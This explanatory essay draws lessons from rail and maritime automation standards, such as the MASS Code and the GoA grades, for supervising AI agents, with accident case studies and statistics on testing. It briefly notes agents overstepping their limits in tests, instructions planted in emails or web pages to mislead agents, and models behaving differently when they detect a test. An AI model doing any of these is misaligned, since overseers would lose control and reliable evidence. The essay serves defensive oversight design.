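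The number of ships per operator matters because several ships can need attention at once. If one operator supervises six ships and each needs five minutes of attention an hour, at random times, the work takes up only half the operator's time. But while the operator is dealing with one ship, the chance that at least one of the other five also needs attention is 1 − (11/12)⁵, or about 35%. Many requests therefore have to wait, and a ship's response time has to include that wait.

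The calculation assumes that the ships' problems are unrelated, but a storm or a lost satellite connection could affect all six at once. AI agents are even more likely to fail together because many of them may use the same model, database or instructions. If a faulty update causes 20 agents to misread refund requests, their supervisor will have to handle 20 problems at once, with less time for each. A company should therefore test whether its supervisor can handle several agents failing together, and provide one control that stops all the agents.

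### How people supervise AI agents now

When Anthropic introduced Claude Code's auto mode, it reported that users approved 93% of the agent's permission requests.

A high approval rate may suggest rubber-stamping, but it doesn't prove it. Suppose two people each review 100 requests, seven of them bad, and each approves 93. One refuses exactly the seven bad requests. The other refuses seven at random and, on average, approves six or seven of the bad ones. Both have the same approval rate, but only the first is an effective safeguard.

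Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows how supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. New users automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does in response to one message.

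Users therefore seem to move from approving steps to watching and stepping in. Anthropic interprets this as experienced users supervising differently, not less, and the higher interruption rate supports that interpretation. But part of the rise has a simpler explanation. Users who have turned off approval requests can no longer correct the agent by refusing one, so they have to interrupt it. The experienced users may also have been different from the start, since people who disliked the agent probably stopped using it.

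Neither figure measures how many problems users missed. Schackmann and colleagues knew the right answer to each of the eight requests in their railway study, so they could count failures. A company could do the same by occasionally inserting requests that its reviewers should refuse, and blocking those requests from taking effect if someone approves them. If a reviewer catches 13 out of 20, the company knows that approval stops only about two-thirds of errors like those. It should run the test at the end of a busy day as well as on a quiet morning, and at the normal rate of requests.

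The same study found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it. The ship designers similarly preferred alerting an operator to making one watch all the time. Such questions help only when the agent recognises that it is unsure, so a company still needs someone else to notice when the agent is confidently wrong.

### Which form of supervision transfers best

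When a supervisor must approve each step, the agent waits for their decision. The harm can't happen until they click, however slowly they read, so the takeover-time condition is easy to meet. The supervisor still has to recognise a bad request, which gets harder as requests become more frequent and more alike. Step-by-step approval is therefore best for actions that are rare and serious, such as releasing software or permanently deleting data.

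Watching an agent and interrupting it is the form of supervision closest to GoA2, and the rail evidence gives little reason to rely on it. The supervisor has to stay attentive while nothing happens, then notice a problem, understand it and act within the time the agent's speed allows. This can work when mistakes are visible, slow to do damage and easy to reverse. For example, a programmer watching an agent edit a separate copy of some code can usually discard a bad change, but someone watching an agent send emails can't recall those already sent.

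Plan approval probably transfers best to work with many steps. The approver considers the plan carefully when there is no emergency, as a ship's master does when approving a voyage plan in advance, and later attends to the exceptions.

The MASS Code requires navigation software to present its plan in a form that allows the master to approve it. The form matters more for agents because they can produce plans far longer than anyone will read. A usable plan would list the irreversible steps first and name the systems the agent will change. A reviewer who can't explain what the plan will do shouldn't approve it.

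Plan approval fails when a plan looks reasonable and the error appears only as the agent carries out the plan. It also works poorly for open-ended tasks. An agent looking for the cause of a software fault may have to change its plan after every discovery, and seeking approval for each change would amount to step approval. A company could let such an agent investigate freely but require an approved plan before it repairs anything.

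The most sensible combination is for a person to approve the plan once, approve serious steps separately, and treat watching as an extra precaution. This ranking is based mostly on transport research and on how each method uses time. An experiment that gave the same flawed agent tasks to supervisors using each method would be a much better basis, and it might show that people read plans no more carefully than they read individual requests.

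### When the agent is faster than any person

A person who supervises a software agent by watching it usually can't take over in time, because software acts in milliseconds. If an agent sends ten emails a second and its user needs three seconds to react, 30 emails will have gone out before the user can stop it.

An agent's speed doesn't matter if it has to wait for approval before acting. A company can also give people more time to step in, for example by holding outgoing emails for ten minutes, releasing them in small batches, or keeping deleted files for a month. These measures only work if someone looks during that time, so a ten-minute delay at 3 a.m. doesn't help if the supervisor starts work at nine.

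Speed causes a problem that is harder to fix by increasing the amount of work to review. If an agent writes 2,000 lines of code in ten minutes and a reviewer can check ten lines a minute, the review will take more than three hours. The agent can wait, but the company may not want it to, and the reviewer will feel pressure to skim. The company has to choose between slowing the agent down, reviewing only the parts that could do serious harm, and acknowledging that nobody has properly checked some of the code.

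An agent that is blocking an intruder from a network can't wait for approval, and a person who arrives two minutes later can only reconnect whatever it has disconnected. A company may still allow this, since a wrongly disconnected computer is usually a small loss, but it shouldn't list the person as a safeguard against wrong disconnections. That protection has to come from limits set beforehand, such as which computers the agent may disconnect and how many at once.

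## Operating limits and what happens when the system leaves them

Limits on an AI agent are easier to enforce when the company also controls the agent's surroundings. Railways also depend on controlling the surroundings, because much of what makes an unattended (GoA4) train safe is outside the train.

Under the Office of Rail and Road's guidance, a GoA4 train may leave a platform only if nothing is on the track ahead or in the gap beside the train. A railway can put sensors along the whole gap, or build barriers at the platform edge so that only the narrow space between barrier and train needs checking. The barriers make the train's task easier without making the train more capable.

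Between stations, the train should be able to detect obstacles wherever safety requires it and the equipment is reasonably practicable. The detection range should increase with speed so that the train can brake in time. If controllers know or have good reason to suspect that someone is on the track, the train may not keep running unattended, because the conditions for that grade of automation no longer hold, even though the train itself has not changed.

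A city metro can meet such conditions because it usually has its own enclosed track and similar trains. Main lines are more varied. The EUG specification has to cover freight, passenger and maintenance trains, and it requires that automatic and conventional trains can share a line. In December 2023, its agreed requirements still went no higher than GoA2, while the railways were working on the system's design for higher grades and on how to automate everything a driver does.

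If the track doesn't match the data sent to the train, automatic driving must disengage until the train receives consistent data. The specification applies this rule only at GoA1 and GoA2, presumably because a driver is in the cab to take over. At higher grades, the railway needs some other response.

### A driverless railway in the desert

Remote surroundings can allow a high grade even on a very long railway. In Western Australia, the mining company Rio Tinto uses driverless trains 2.4 kilometres long to carry iron ore from 16 mines to the coast. The Government of Western Australia's *McGowan Government congratulates Rio Tinto on AutoHaul* gives the network's length as 1,700 kilometres. Staff monitor it from Perth, 1,500 kilometres away. According to Rio Tinto's *Finding better ways to provide the materials the world needs*, the network is the largest privately owned one in Australia, so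 one company controls both the track and the trains.

The public can still get onto the track. Rail Skills Hub's *Rio Tinto’s driverless train system was a world first in rail technology* counts 42 public level crossings, about one for every 40 kilometres of the network. Robotics and Automation News' *Rio Tinto makes first delivery of iron ore with ‘world’s largest robot’* reports that all have cameras. Equipping 42 crossings is manageable, but a busy main line would have far more places to protect and would also carry other companies' trains.

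Even in the desert, Rio Tinto automated its trains before removing the drivers. When the national rail safety regulator approved driverless running in 2018, trains were already covering more than 65% of their kilometres automatically with drivers on board to intervene, according to iTnews' *Rio Tinto's autonomous trains get regulatory approval*. The same trains would need a new assessment before running on a suburban passenger line, whatever their grade in the desert.

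### Closed track for an AI agent

An agent's surroundings are the systems it can access and the people who can contact it. A company can restrict the agent's access to systems by giving it a limited account. For example, an agent that answers questions about orders needs to read them but doesn't need to change them.

An isolated test environment, a copy of the company's systems without live data or passwords, is the closest equivalent to a metro's enclosed track. It protects the company only if nothing inside it connects to the real systems. If a test version of a shop still uses the real email service, an agent practising there can send real customers hundreds of messages.

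Spending caps have to limit the total as well as each payment. An agent with a $50 limit per refund could still give away $50,000 in 1,000 refunds, but a daily cap of $500 would stop it after ten. The payment system should enforce the cap, because an agent that has lost count of its refunds can't enforce it reliably.

An agent's equivalent of a level crossing is any place where outsiders can put content that the agent will read, such as an inbox, a web page or an uploaded file. Any of these could contain instructions meant to mislead the agent. A company might reasonably let an agent pay invoices from its own purchasing system without approval, but not invoices that arrive by email from strangers.

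Rail's practice of basing permissions on surroundings therefore works well for agents too, but companies need to check those surroundings more often. A new level crossing has to be planned, whereas an employee can connect an agent to a new mailbox in a minute. A permission that depends on the agent's surroundings should lapse when the agent's connections change and stay suspended until someone has reviewed them.

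### From a faulty part to an unsafe ship

The MASS Code has a more detailed vocabulary for limits than the rail grades. It separates the limits of one system from those of the whole ship, and describes what should happen when the system or the ship leaves its limits. The definitions below paraphrase the code in the IMO report. The invented examples concern a cargo ship and an agent that moves customer records to a new database.

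| Term | Meaning | Cargo ship | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operational design domain | Conditions in which one system works as intended | A camera works in clear air | A tool reads files in one known format |
| Operational envelope | Capabilities and limits of the whole ship | Waves up to two metres, and a working link to shore | Up to 10,000 records, with a tested backup |
| Degraded state | A system is outside its domain, but the ship is still within its envelope | Fog blinds the camera, but radar still gives enough warning | The tool can't read some files, but a second tool can |
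| Fallback state | A planned state for when the ship can't stay within its envelope | Slow down and hold position | Finish the current record, stop and alert someone |
| Contingency plan | What to do if the ship goes beyond a fallback state | Call a tug | Restore the backup |
| Unsafe state | Outside the envelope, not in a fallback state, and able to cause an accident | Drifting towards rocks | Writing addresses to the wrong customers' records |

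The distinction between degraded and fallback states is useful because one fault doesn't always have to stop the whole operation. The code isn't entirely consistent about it, since its chapter on system design uses "fallback state" for a system that continues at reduced performance, which sounds more like a degraded state. A company writing rules for an agent should keep the two apart, because the agent may continue its work in a degraded state but not in a fallback state.

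### One lost connection

Suppose a remote operator supervises the cargo ship over a satellite link, with a radio link as backup. The code calls for connectivity to stay at full capacity after any single failure, so if the satellite link fails, the radio link should be enough. The ship is then in a degraded state and should alert its operators that it has lost its backup. If bad weather then slows the radio link, the ship should send the most important data first, following a ranking its owner set in advance.

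Then the radio link fails too. This ship's envelope included a working link, so the ship has to enter a fallback state. Its engines and electrical systems should be able to support that state without a connection, and the ship should be able to drop anchor automatically. Anchoring may be sensible in shallow water but impossible in deep water, where the ship might slow down and hold its position instead. A ship may therefore need several fallback states, and its safety record has a table listing the conditions for entering each one and the planned response.

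The ship is also supposed to notify its remote operators when it enters a fallback state, but it can't do so if it has lost its connection. The operators should be able to see the connection's status, and they have to treat silence as a warning. An agent that has crashed likewise can't report the crash, so a separate program should raise the alarm when a regular progress report fails to arrive.

If the anchor drags in a storm, the ship has left its fallback state and is unsafe, so the contingency plan begins. A ship also becomes unsafe if it leaves its envelope and can't enter a fallback state. The code lists this as a separate reason for an alert.

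Rødseth and colleagues describe how a ship could move between some of these states. When traffic becomes too dense, the automation signals a remote operator to take over and keeps control in the meantime. If the operator doesn't take over by the deadline, the automation puts the ship into what they call a "minimum risk condition", such as stopping and holding position. They avoid the word "safe" because a ship at sea with a stopped engine may not be safe.

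An agent's requests for help also need a deadline and a default action. If an agent asks whether to send a batch of refunds and nobody answers within a day, it should cancel or hold the batch. If it sent the refunds anyway, asking for approval would only have delayed them.

### Approving conditions instead of places

In 2021, Rødseth and colleagues reviewed guidelines for approving autonomous ships and found that nearly all tied approval to a particular area. Moving a ship to a new route could therefore require a costly new approval. They propose approving the ship for a set of conditions instead, such as water depth, traffic density and wave height. The approval would then carry over to a new route if every condition on that route falls within the approved set.

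In their example, a return voyage between Orkanger and Trondheim in Norway has 20 stages, which they reduce to six types, such as transit through sheltered water. Another route made up of the same types of stage, within the same limits, wouldn't need approval from scratch.

A company could approve an agent's work in the same way. For example, it could approve an agent to move up to 10,000 customer records if they have a tested backup and contain no health data. The agent could then move a backed-up database of 4,000 shoppers, but not one of 4,000 patients. Setting conditions like these is much better than approving "the marketing database", because that database may contain quite different data next year.

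The method works only if the list includes every condition that matters. If the list had left out health data, the patients' records would also have qualified. Rødseth and colleagues acknowledge that researchers are still working on how to make an envelope complete. The problem is probably harder for agents, because the hazards at sea are fairly well known and those in office data aren't.

They also require that every situation in the envelope have exactly one division of responsibility for each function, with no gaps or overlaps. Overlaps are easy to create in an agent's permissions. If an agent may issue refunds of up to $50 without approval, but refunds to new customers need approval, both rules cover a $30 refund to a new customer. The company has to decide which rule takes priority, and the stricter one is the natural choice.

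### A train that ran the wrong way

An envelope is useful only if something detects when the system has left it. On 1 June 2019, an unattended train on Yokohama's Kanazawa Seaside Line left a terminus in the wrong direction and, about eight seconds later, hit the buffer at the end of the track at about 25 kilometres an hour. The collision injured 17 of the 25 passengers, 12 of them seriously.

The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) traced the accident to a broken wire that carried the command to run outbound. The wire had probably been touching a metal part of the train since manufacture, and vibration wore away the insulation. When the wire broke, the equipment controlling the motors no longer received an outbound command, so it used the last direction in its memory.

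At first, this memory hid the fault. The wire broke during an outbound trip more than half an hour before the accident, when the remembered direction was still correct. The next trip was inbound and used a different wire. When the train was due to go outbound again, the motors received no new direction, so they kept the remembered one and drove the train inbound, into the buffer.

Two checks also failed. Ground equipment received a signal that the train was set to run outbound, but the signal came from the circuit that selected the front driving desk, not from the wire to the motors. The train's detector for backward movement worked only when a direction command was present, so the broken wire that caused the wrong movement also disabled the detector that might have caught it.

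According to the Board, the line's older trains had no such memory and presumably wouldn't have moved after the same fault. The new trains didn't need the memory for normal running. After the accident, the operator changed the software so that the motors work only when exactly one of the two direction wires is live. The ground equipment now gets its information from the same wires, and the train brakes if it moves when neither is live.

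The Board contrasted this train with a staffed one, whose crew would be expected to notice the wrong movement and make an emergency stop. A crew would have had about eight seconds, so it might not have prevented the collision either. But on a train with no crew, the system has to detect every such failure itself.

The first lesson for agents is that they should stop work when an instruction is missing. Suppose a setting connects an agent to the test database. If someone deletes the setting and the software reconnects to the last database it used, the agent could start deleting live records. The software should not connect to any database until someone restores the setting.

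The accident also shows why confirmation has to come from checking the actual result. An agent that reports making a backup may only have issued the command. Before the agent deletes the originals, a separate check should open the backup and count the records.

### A collision after a return to manual control

Handing control back to a person can create its own risks. On 24 May 2021, a driver was manually moving an empty train that had malfunctioned on Kuala Lumpur's automated Kelana Jaya line when it collided in a tunnel with a train carrying 213 passengers. Malay Mail (2021) reported that the collision seriously injured more than 60 of the passengers.

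A government committee found that the driver and the control centre had disregarded critical procedures while trying to reset the train's communications equipment and return it to automatic operation. The train went north instead of south to the depot. Controllers had held the passenger train at a station for about ten minutes, then let it leave without accurate confirmation that the other train was back in automatic mode.

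Free Malaysia Today's *Critical SOPs were ignored in LRT crash* (2021) adds that the driver was supposed to report periodically which section of track he was on, but hadn't. This suggests the controllers relied on him to tell them where the train was. These details come from the transport minister's summary of the findings, so they explain less about the equipment than the Japanese report does.

The sequence began with a technical fault, and Selangor Journal lists both technical issues and the failure of communication among the causes. Human error was therefore only part of the cause, and the collision does not by itself show that more automation was the answer. The staff had to do unfamiliar work when they had the least information. A technical lock that held the passenger train until the other train's position was certain might have prevented the collision despite the staff's mistakes.

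According to guidance from Britain's Office of Rail and Road, someone who drives a failed GoA4 train, from on board or remotely, should have a clear view of the track ahead and stay below a set speed. Manual control is therefore another mode with its own operating limits.

For agents, the danger is greatest when several work on the same data. Suppose an agent that updates a shop's stock figures fails, and a second agent that sells the stock is on hold while an employee corrects the figures by hand. If a manager assumes the corrections are finished and restarts the second agent, it may sell items the shop doesn't have. The hold should stay in place until someone has checked the figures, not just heard that a colleague was fixing them.

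### Who may restart, and when

Under the British guidance, the conditions for restarting a train depend on why it stopped. A train that stopped between stations for a reason other than an obstacle may continue once its own control system confirms that it is in a safe condition. If no confirmation arrives within a set time, staff treat the train as failed and begin to recover it.

After stopping for an obstacle, the train needs the authorised person's decision and written record described earlier. The sensor can detect an object but can't establish how it got there or whether there are more.

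If unattended running has stopped for more than 24 hours, a train must check the whole line before unattended trains carry passengers again. An empty GoA4 train may do this, but it must run slowly enough to stop before hitting anything it detects.

This part of the rail guidance is especially useful for AI agents. An agent that stops because a website is briefly unavailable can retry automatically if repeating the action is harmless. If it stops because two account balances don't match, someone should find the cause before it continues. After a long pause, the agent should check whether conditions have changed. Otherwise, an agent that stopped on Friday could resume on Monday using Friday's prices and a plan that somebody has since cancelled.

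The written record matters because a "resume" button makes it easy to restart without finding out what happened. An entry such as "Supplier sent the invoice twice, duplicate removed, totals now match" is evidence that someone investigated. But people can also fill in the record without thinking, especially if the agent stops often. If an agent does 200 tasks a day and stops unnecessarily in 5% of them, someone has to deal with ten false alarms. At ten minutes each, that takes an hour and 40 minutes a day, and before long people will probably write "checked, fine" every time. The company should then improve the check that causes the stops or give the agent simpler work.

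### Work left half finished

A stopped train is usually safe, at least for a while. Passengers can't stay in a tunnel indefinitely, so the British guidance also requires an evacuation plan and either a "limp home" mode or a way for staff to reach the train. A stopped ship can drift, and a stopped agent may leave its work in a worse condition than if it had never started.

Suppose an agent is paying 100 employees and stops after the first 40. The other 60 have not been paid, and if the agent starts again from the beginning, it will pay the first 40 twice. To make a restart safe, the company can give each payment a unique reference and have the payment system reject any reference it has already processed.

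Databases offer a stronger protection called a transaction, a group of changes that either all take effect or none do. If an agent stops in the middle of one, the database keeps the old records. But a transaction in one database can't undo an email or a payment made through another company. When a task includes an irreversible step like these, the agent should prepare and check everything else first and do that step last.

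An agent that loses its passwords in an emergency stop can't clean up what it has left behind, so a separate program with its own limited access should be able to do this. The company should decide in advance whether the agent stops immediately or finishes the current record first. Stopping immediately is better if the agent is sending private data to a stranger, while finishing the record may be better if it is only working too slowly.

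### How far an action can be undone

Neither the rail table of functions nor the ship code's description of modes includes reversibility, perhaps because nobody can undo a collision. Reversibility should be one of the main criteria for classifying AI agents, because much of their work is on files and records that a company can restore.

Whether an action is reversible isn't always obvious. Restoring the previous version of a document undoes an edit completely. Refunding a mistaken charge returns the money, but the customer may already have missed a rent payment because of the charge. Once a stranger has read a confidential email, the disclosure can't be undone.

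An action also stops being reversible when the backup expires or someone else acts on the result. If a company keeps deleted files for 30 days, a deletion that nobody notices in that time becomes permanent. A wrong price on a website takes seconds to correct, but the shop may have to honour the orders that customers have already placed. A permission that relies on reversibility should therefore require a check while the action can still be undone.

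The number of actions matters too. If undoing one edit by hand takes a minute, undoing 1,000 takes almost 17 hours. A company might therefore require a review after every 50 such edits, even though each one is harmless by itself. The company should also practise the undo procedure, because a backup that nobody has ever restored may not work.

### Whether an agent can tell that it is outside its limits

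Under the MASS Code, an autonomous system should be able to detect whether it is within its design domain. Many ship systems can do this with instruments that measure wind speed, wave height or signal strength. Some of an agent's limits are just as measurable. Separate software can check, for example, how much the agent has spent, how many records it has changed and which account it is using.

Other limits depend on what someone meant. An agent allowed to "tidy up the project folder" has to judge whether that includes deleting old drafts. The evidence from 2026 gives little reason to rely on this judgement. In the tests by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, agents sometimes overstepped even in runs where they consulted the user, so asking one question doesn't show that an agent has recognised all its limits.

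Anthropic's 2026 study of Claude Code in real use is more encouraging. The agent asked for clarification on complex tasks, which suggests that it can recognise some kinds of uncertainty. But we can't tell from these requests how often it should have asked and didn't.

A more basic problem is that if an agent has misunderstood its instructions, it will use the same misunderstanding to judge whether it is following them. Similarly, the Yokohama train's detector for backward movement needed the same direction command that had failed. A second model may help, but it needs access to the original instructions, because it may repeat the mistake if it sees only the first agent's summary.

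An agent's own doubts are still useful as an extra reason to stop. If it reports that it may be outside its limits, the company loses little by having it pause at a safe point. But if it reports that it is within them, that report shouldn't override a separate check or remove the need for approval.

A company can measure how well an agent detects its limits by changing the conditions during a test. For example, it might start the agent on a harmless practice database, then swap in one labelled as live and see whether the agent stops. An agent that stops in 17 of 20 trials is helpful, but the company still needs another safeguard for the cases the agent misses.

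## The evidence needed before supervision is reduced

An agent that stops in 17 of 20 trials might improve on a distracted supervisor but be a poor replacement for a careful one. Railways and shipping use this kind of comparison to decide when a system may take over work from people, and they require the system to be at least as safe as the people were.

### The equivalence test

The Office of Rail and Road applies the test at two scales. A technical system that takes over a function should perform it at least as safely as people did, and the railway as a whole must achieve an outcome at least as good as one with human drivers and signallers. A railway could meet the first requirement but not the second if, for example, the new system braked and closed doors better than staff did but nobody noticed damaged track any more.

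The MASS Code's standard is the level of safety, security and environmental protection "expected of a conventional ship". This is vaguer, because conventional ships differ in age, crew and trade, and the code doesn't specify which to compare against. The company seeking approval must agree with the government responsible for the ship on the criteria and a plan for assessing them.

*Framework for Generic Risk Assessment Tool for MASS Concepts* (2020), a report for the European Maritime Safety Agency, describes one tool for judging whether new automation is at least as safe as conventional shipping. The user breaks a voyage into phases, operations and functions, then lists the actions that people or software perform in each function. The MASS Code now includes the tool among its suggested risk assessment methods.

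Equivalence is a modest standard, since a system that replaces bad supervision only has to match it. But applying the standard requires knowing how safe the people were. Railways and shipping have long accident records, whereas a company may know how many invoices its clerks process but not how many they get wrong. It could estimate this by having someone recheck 1,000 finished invoices. If ten contain errors, the clerks' error rate is about 1%.

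The company should do this before it introduces an agent. Afterwards, the clerks may handle only the difficult invoices that the agent passes on, and their error rate would rise for that reason alone.

### When no person does the same work

Suppose a clerk processes 50 invoices a day and gets 1% of them wrong, which is one mistake every two days. An agent with a tenth of the clerk's error rate (0.1%) that processes 5,000 invoices a day makes five mistakes a day, ten times as many as the clerk.

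The fair comparison depends on what the agent replaces. If 100 clerks used to process the same 5,000 invoices, they made about 50 mistakes a day, and the agent is much safer. If the company takes on far more work because the agent is cheap, the extra mistakes are new, and the company should compare the total harm with the total before it used the agent.

Some agents do work that no person does, such as reading every connection to a large network as it happens, so their performance can't be compared with a person's. A company could instead compare how much damage intruders did before and after it introduced such an agent, and count the computers that the agent disconnected by mistake.

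An agent's speed can also make a single misunderstanding more expensive. A clerk who misreads a refund rule might issue 20 wrong refunds before a colleague notices, but an agent might issue 2,000 in the same time. A company should therefore compare the agent with the clerk on their worst plausible days as well as their average ones.

If there is no useful baseline, the company has to set an absolute limit, such as losses of no more than $10,000 a year. The limit is a decision about how much risk to accept, and calling it "as safe as a person" would hide that.

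### From a design to a certificate

The MASS Code sets out five approval steps, which may overlap. The table summarises them and adds equivalents for an agent that issues refunds.

| Step | What the company seeking approval provides for a ship | Equivalent for a refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary design | Concept of operations, first design documents and a broad risk assessment | A description of the refunds, the tools and what could go wrong |
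| Preliminary approval | Detailed risk assessment, division of tasks, departures from existing rules, and a test plan | A permission table, the reviewers' expected workload and a test plan |
| Testing | Results of simulations, system tests and full-scale trials | Results on old requests, then on live requests that a person approves |
| Final approval | Final designs, test results linked to the plan, and the case for equivalence | A comparison with the staff's error rate, judged by someone who can refuse |
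| Operation | Updated documents if the approved assumptions change | The same, with regular checks of completed refunds |

The government approves the test plan before it approves the ship. The plan should cover incorrect and unexpected inputs, how the system reacts to faults, and its fallback states. Approving the plan first is the most useful part of this process for AI agents, because a company that writes its plan after seeing the results can leave out the tests its agent failed.

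Simulation may form part of the testing but shouldn't replace full-scale tests. The same limit makes sense for agents. Testing an agent on old refund requests is cheap and harmless, but those customers can't reply, change their minds or try to trick the agent.

A government can also issue a provisional certificate, which lets a ship start operating during the testing step. The individual systems must first pass their tests, and the government must accept any simulation results. The certificate limits testing to a stated period and area. The ship should also have extra safeguards during the tests, such as running in a different mode from the final design. A ship designed to sail without a crew might carry one during the tests.

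Rio Tinto's trains covered most of their distance automatically with drivers on board before they ran without drivers. Paris took a similar approach when it converted Line 1 of its busy metro from driven to unattended trains while keeping the line open. Automated trains began carrying passengers in November 2011 and shared the track with driven trains until December 2012. Both served the same stations and passengers, so the operator had an unusually good baseline for comparison.

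Shipping has tried the same approach with the Norwegian container ship *Yara Birkeland*, which began commercial service in 2022 with a crew, under a plan to test its autonomous systems for two years before sailing without one. Testing for two years doesn't establish how much evidence is enough, because that depends on how many voyages the ship makes, in what conditions, and what goes wrong.

### How much a clean record proves

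If a system has no failures in *n* independent trials, there is a simple estimate of how high its failure rate could still be:

**95% upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3/n**

To see why, suppose each trial has a probability *p* of failure. The chance of *n* trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the solution is close to −ln(0.05)/n, or about 3/n.

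After 100 clean trials, the bound is 3%, and after 500 it is 0.6%. A company would need about 300 trials without an error to show that an agent does better than clerks who get 1% of invoices wrong. A ship making two voyages a week would complete about 208 in two years. Even if none had a dangerous failure, that record would be compatible with a failure rate of about one in 70 voyages.

A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. An agent with one failure in 100 trials could have a true failure rate as high as 4.7%, and the company would need about 158 trials in total, with no second failure, to bring the bound back to 3%.

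The formula also assumes that the company decides in advance how many trials to run. An agent with a true failure rate of 3% has about a 5% chance of completing 100 trials without a failure. If the company runs ten batches of 100 and reports the best one, the chance that at least one batch has no failures is about 39%.

Testing alone is not a practical way to show that a failure is very rare. The Office of Rail and Road lists EN 50129, a European standard for signalling electronics, among the key standards for analysing the risks of GoA4. Its most demanding safety level covers dangerous failure rates between one in a billion and one in 100 million per hour for each function. Demonstrating a rate below one in a billion would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is more than 340 years for a fleet of 1,000 trains running day and night. Demonstrating a rate below one in 100 million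 would take the same fleet 34 years.

Railway engineers therefore also analyse the design. They work out how each part can fail, how often it is likely to, and which combinations of failures would be dangerous. If two independent checks each fail in one hour out of 100,000, both should fail in the same hour only once in ten billion hours. This calculation depends on the failures being independent, but in the Yokohama accident, one broken wire both caused the wrong movement and disabled the detector meant to catch it.

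A language model can't be analysed this way at present, because nobody has a list of its parts with a known failure rate for each. But the ordinary software around it often can. A payment system that rejects anything over $500 is simple enough to inspect, test thoroughly and perhaps prove correct. Where a failure would be disastrous, a company should rely on this kind of limit and use trial results to decide how much freedom the agent has within it.

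### Utah's prescribing pilot

Bruce (2026) reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that in October 2026 Utah allowed an AI system from the company Nolla Health to write initial prescriptions for acne. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of physician review. For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription before the patient receives it. For the next 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions by itself and a physician reviews them daily. After that, a physician reviews a sample each week. The pilot ends on 5 October 2027.

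A company could stage an AI agent's permissions in almost exactly the same way. If the first 100 prescriptions contain no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is 3%. At that rate, 15 of the next 500 patients would receive a seriously wrong prescription before a physician reviewed it. After 500 prescriptions with no serious errors, the upper bound falls to 0.6%, or six patients in every 1,000.

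Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a mistake could do. The system treats only adults without severe acne and must choose from preapproved treatments applied to the skin. A physician who finds a mistake the next day can usually correct it before it does much damage. The same numbers would be far too weak as evidence for a system prescribing a drug that could kill someone with one wrong dose.

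The calculation also depends on what counts as an error. Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the system's recommendations in real cases. If the true rate were exactly 96%, a physician would disagree with about four of the first 100 prescriptions, and the chance of no disagreements would be less than 2%. Some disagreements may reflect only a preference between two reasonable creams. The pilot therefore needs a rule, written in advance, for which disagreements should delay the next stage.

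Reviewers also miss errors. If physicians notice only half of the serious errors, 100 apparently clean cases give a bound of 6% instead of 3%. A company can estimate what share its own reviewers catch by inserting bad requests, as described earlier. If they catch 13 out of 20, it should divide its bound by 0.65.

An earlier Utah pilot, in which the company Doctronic's system renews existing prescriptions for chronic conditions, explicitly makes each reduction in supervision depend on results. According to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), physicians first approve every renewal. The pilot must show consistent safety in that phase before it moves to reviewing renewals soon after they are issued, and it must be judged safe in both phases before random sampling begins. When the system and a physician disagree,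 someone analyses the case and scores its risk. This is much better than widening an agent's permissions just because it has reached its hundredth case.

Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's account of the Doctronic pilot, adds that physicians must review the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, and about 10% of them after that. If they find no errors in the first 250, the upper bound on the error rate for that class is 1.2%. Counting by class is sensible because a good record with blood pressure drugs is weak evidence about antidepressants.

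Eleven of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. The state refused, saying that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a reasonable defence of the first phase, but it can't justify the later phases, which remove that protection. Justifying those requires evidence of how the system performs by itself.

Sampling is also slow to reveal rare errors. Suppose a system renews 1,000 prescriptions a month and makes ten mistakes, and physicians review a random 100 of the renewals. They have only about a 65% chance of seeing any of the mistakes. A company that switches to sampling its agent's work should therefore check all the most serious cases and sample the rest.

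### What has to happen after a change

A good record is evidence only about the system that produced it. Under the MASS Code in the IMO report, inspectors check and test a ship's functions in regular annual, intermediate and renewal surveys. The ship needs an additional survey after major changes to its autonomous or remote systems. These may include software updates that could affect compatibility, security or stability, repairs after a serious failure, changes to the concept of operations, and changes to the list of remote operations centres.

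If a change alters the concept of operations, the owner repeats only the affected part of the risk assessment, and the government may decide how much work is necessary. The code's example is adding a second ship to a remote operations centre, which may require a review even if nothing on the first ship has changed.

All of these triggers work for AI agents. The closest equivalents are a new model, new instructions, a new tool, a serious mistake, a new kind of task, and more agents for the same supervisor. The difficulty is that they can occur more often for agents. A ship might go months without a major change, while a software supplier can replace the model behind an agent overnight.

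Suppose an agent handles 100 cases a month and its supplier updates the model every month. No version completes more than 100 cases, so the bound for each version never falls below 3%. Reaching 0.6% would take five months without an update.

A small update probably leaves most of an agent's behaviour unchanged, so discarding the agent's whole record after every update would be too strict, but ignoring updates would be too lax. A company could keep a fixed set of several hundred old cases, run each new version on them, and look closely at every answer that changed. If few changed, it might keep the agent's permissions for routine work and restore human approval for serious actions until the new version had its own record. This works only if the company controls when updates happen, or at least knows about them beforehand.

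Variety in tasks causes a similar problem. If 500 clean trials cover ten kinds of task equally, there are only 50 trials of each, and the bound for any one kind is 6%. A pooled result could also hide a task that the agent does very badly. An agent that answers questions well but cancels accounts badly may have an excellent overall record, because customers ask questions far more often.

### When an agent recognises a test

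The 3/n calculation requires the trials to resemble real work. Trials of an AI agent may look realistic to the tester but still be unrepresentative, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses catastrophic risks from the company's own models, lists as a limitation that awareness of being tested may be more common than the company believes. If it is, 500 clean trials could show only that the agent behaves well when it suspects someone is checking.

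A train's brakes work the same whether or not an inspector is on board. People sometimes behave better during an inspection, but a ship's officer usually can't keep that up through months of ordinary voyages. An agent may face hundreds of artificial tests in an afternoon, many with features that could reveal they are tests, such as invented company names or an unusually tempting password.

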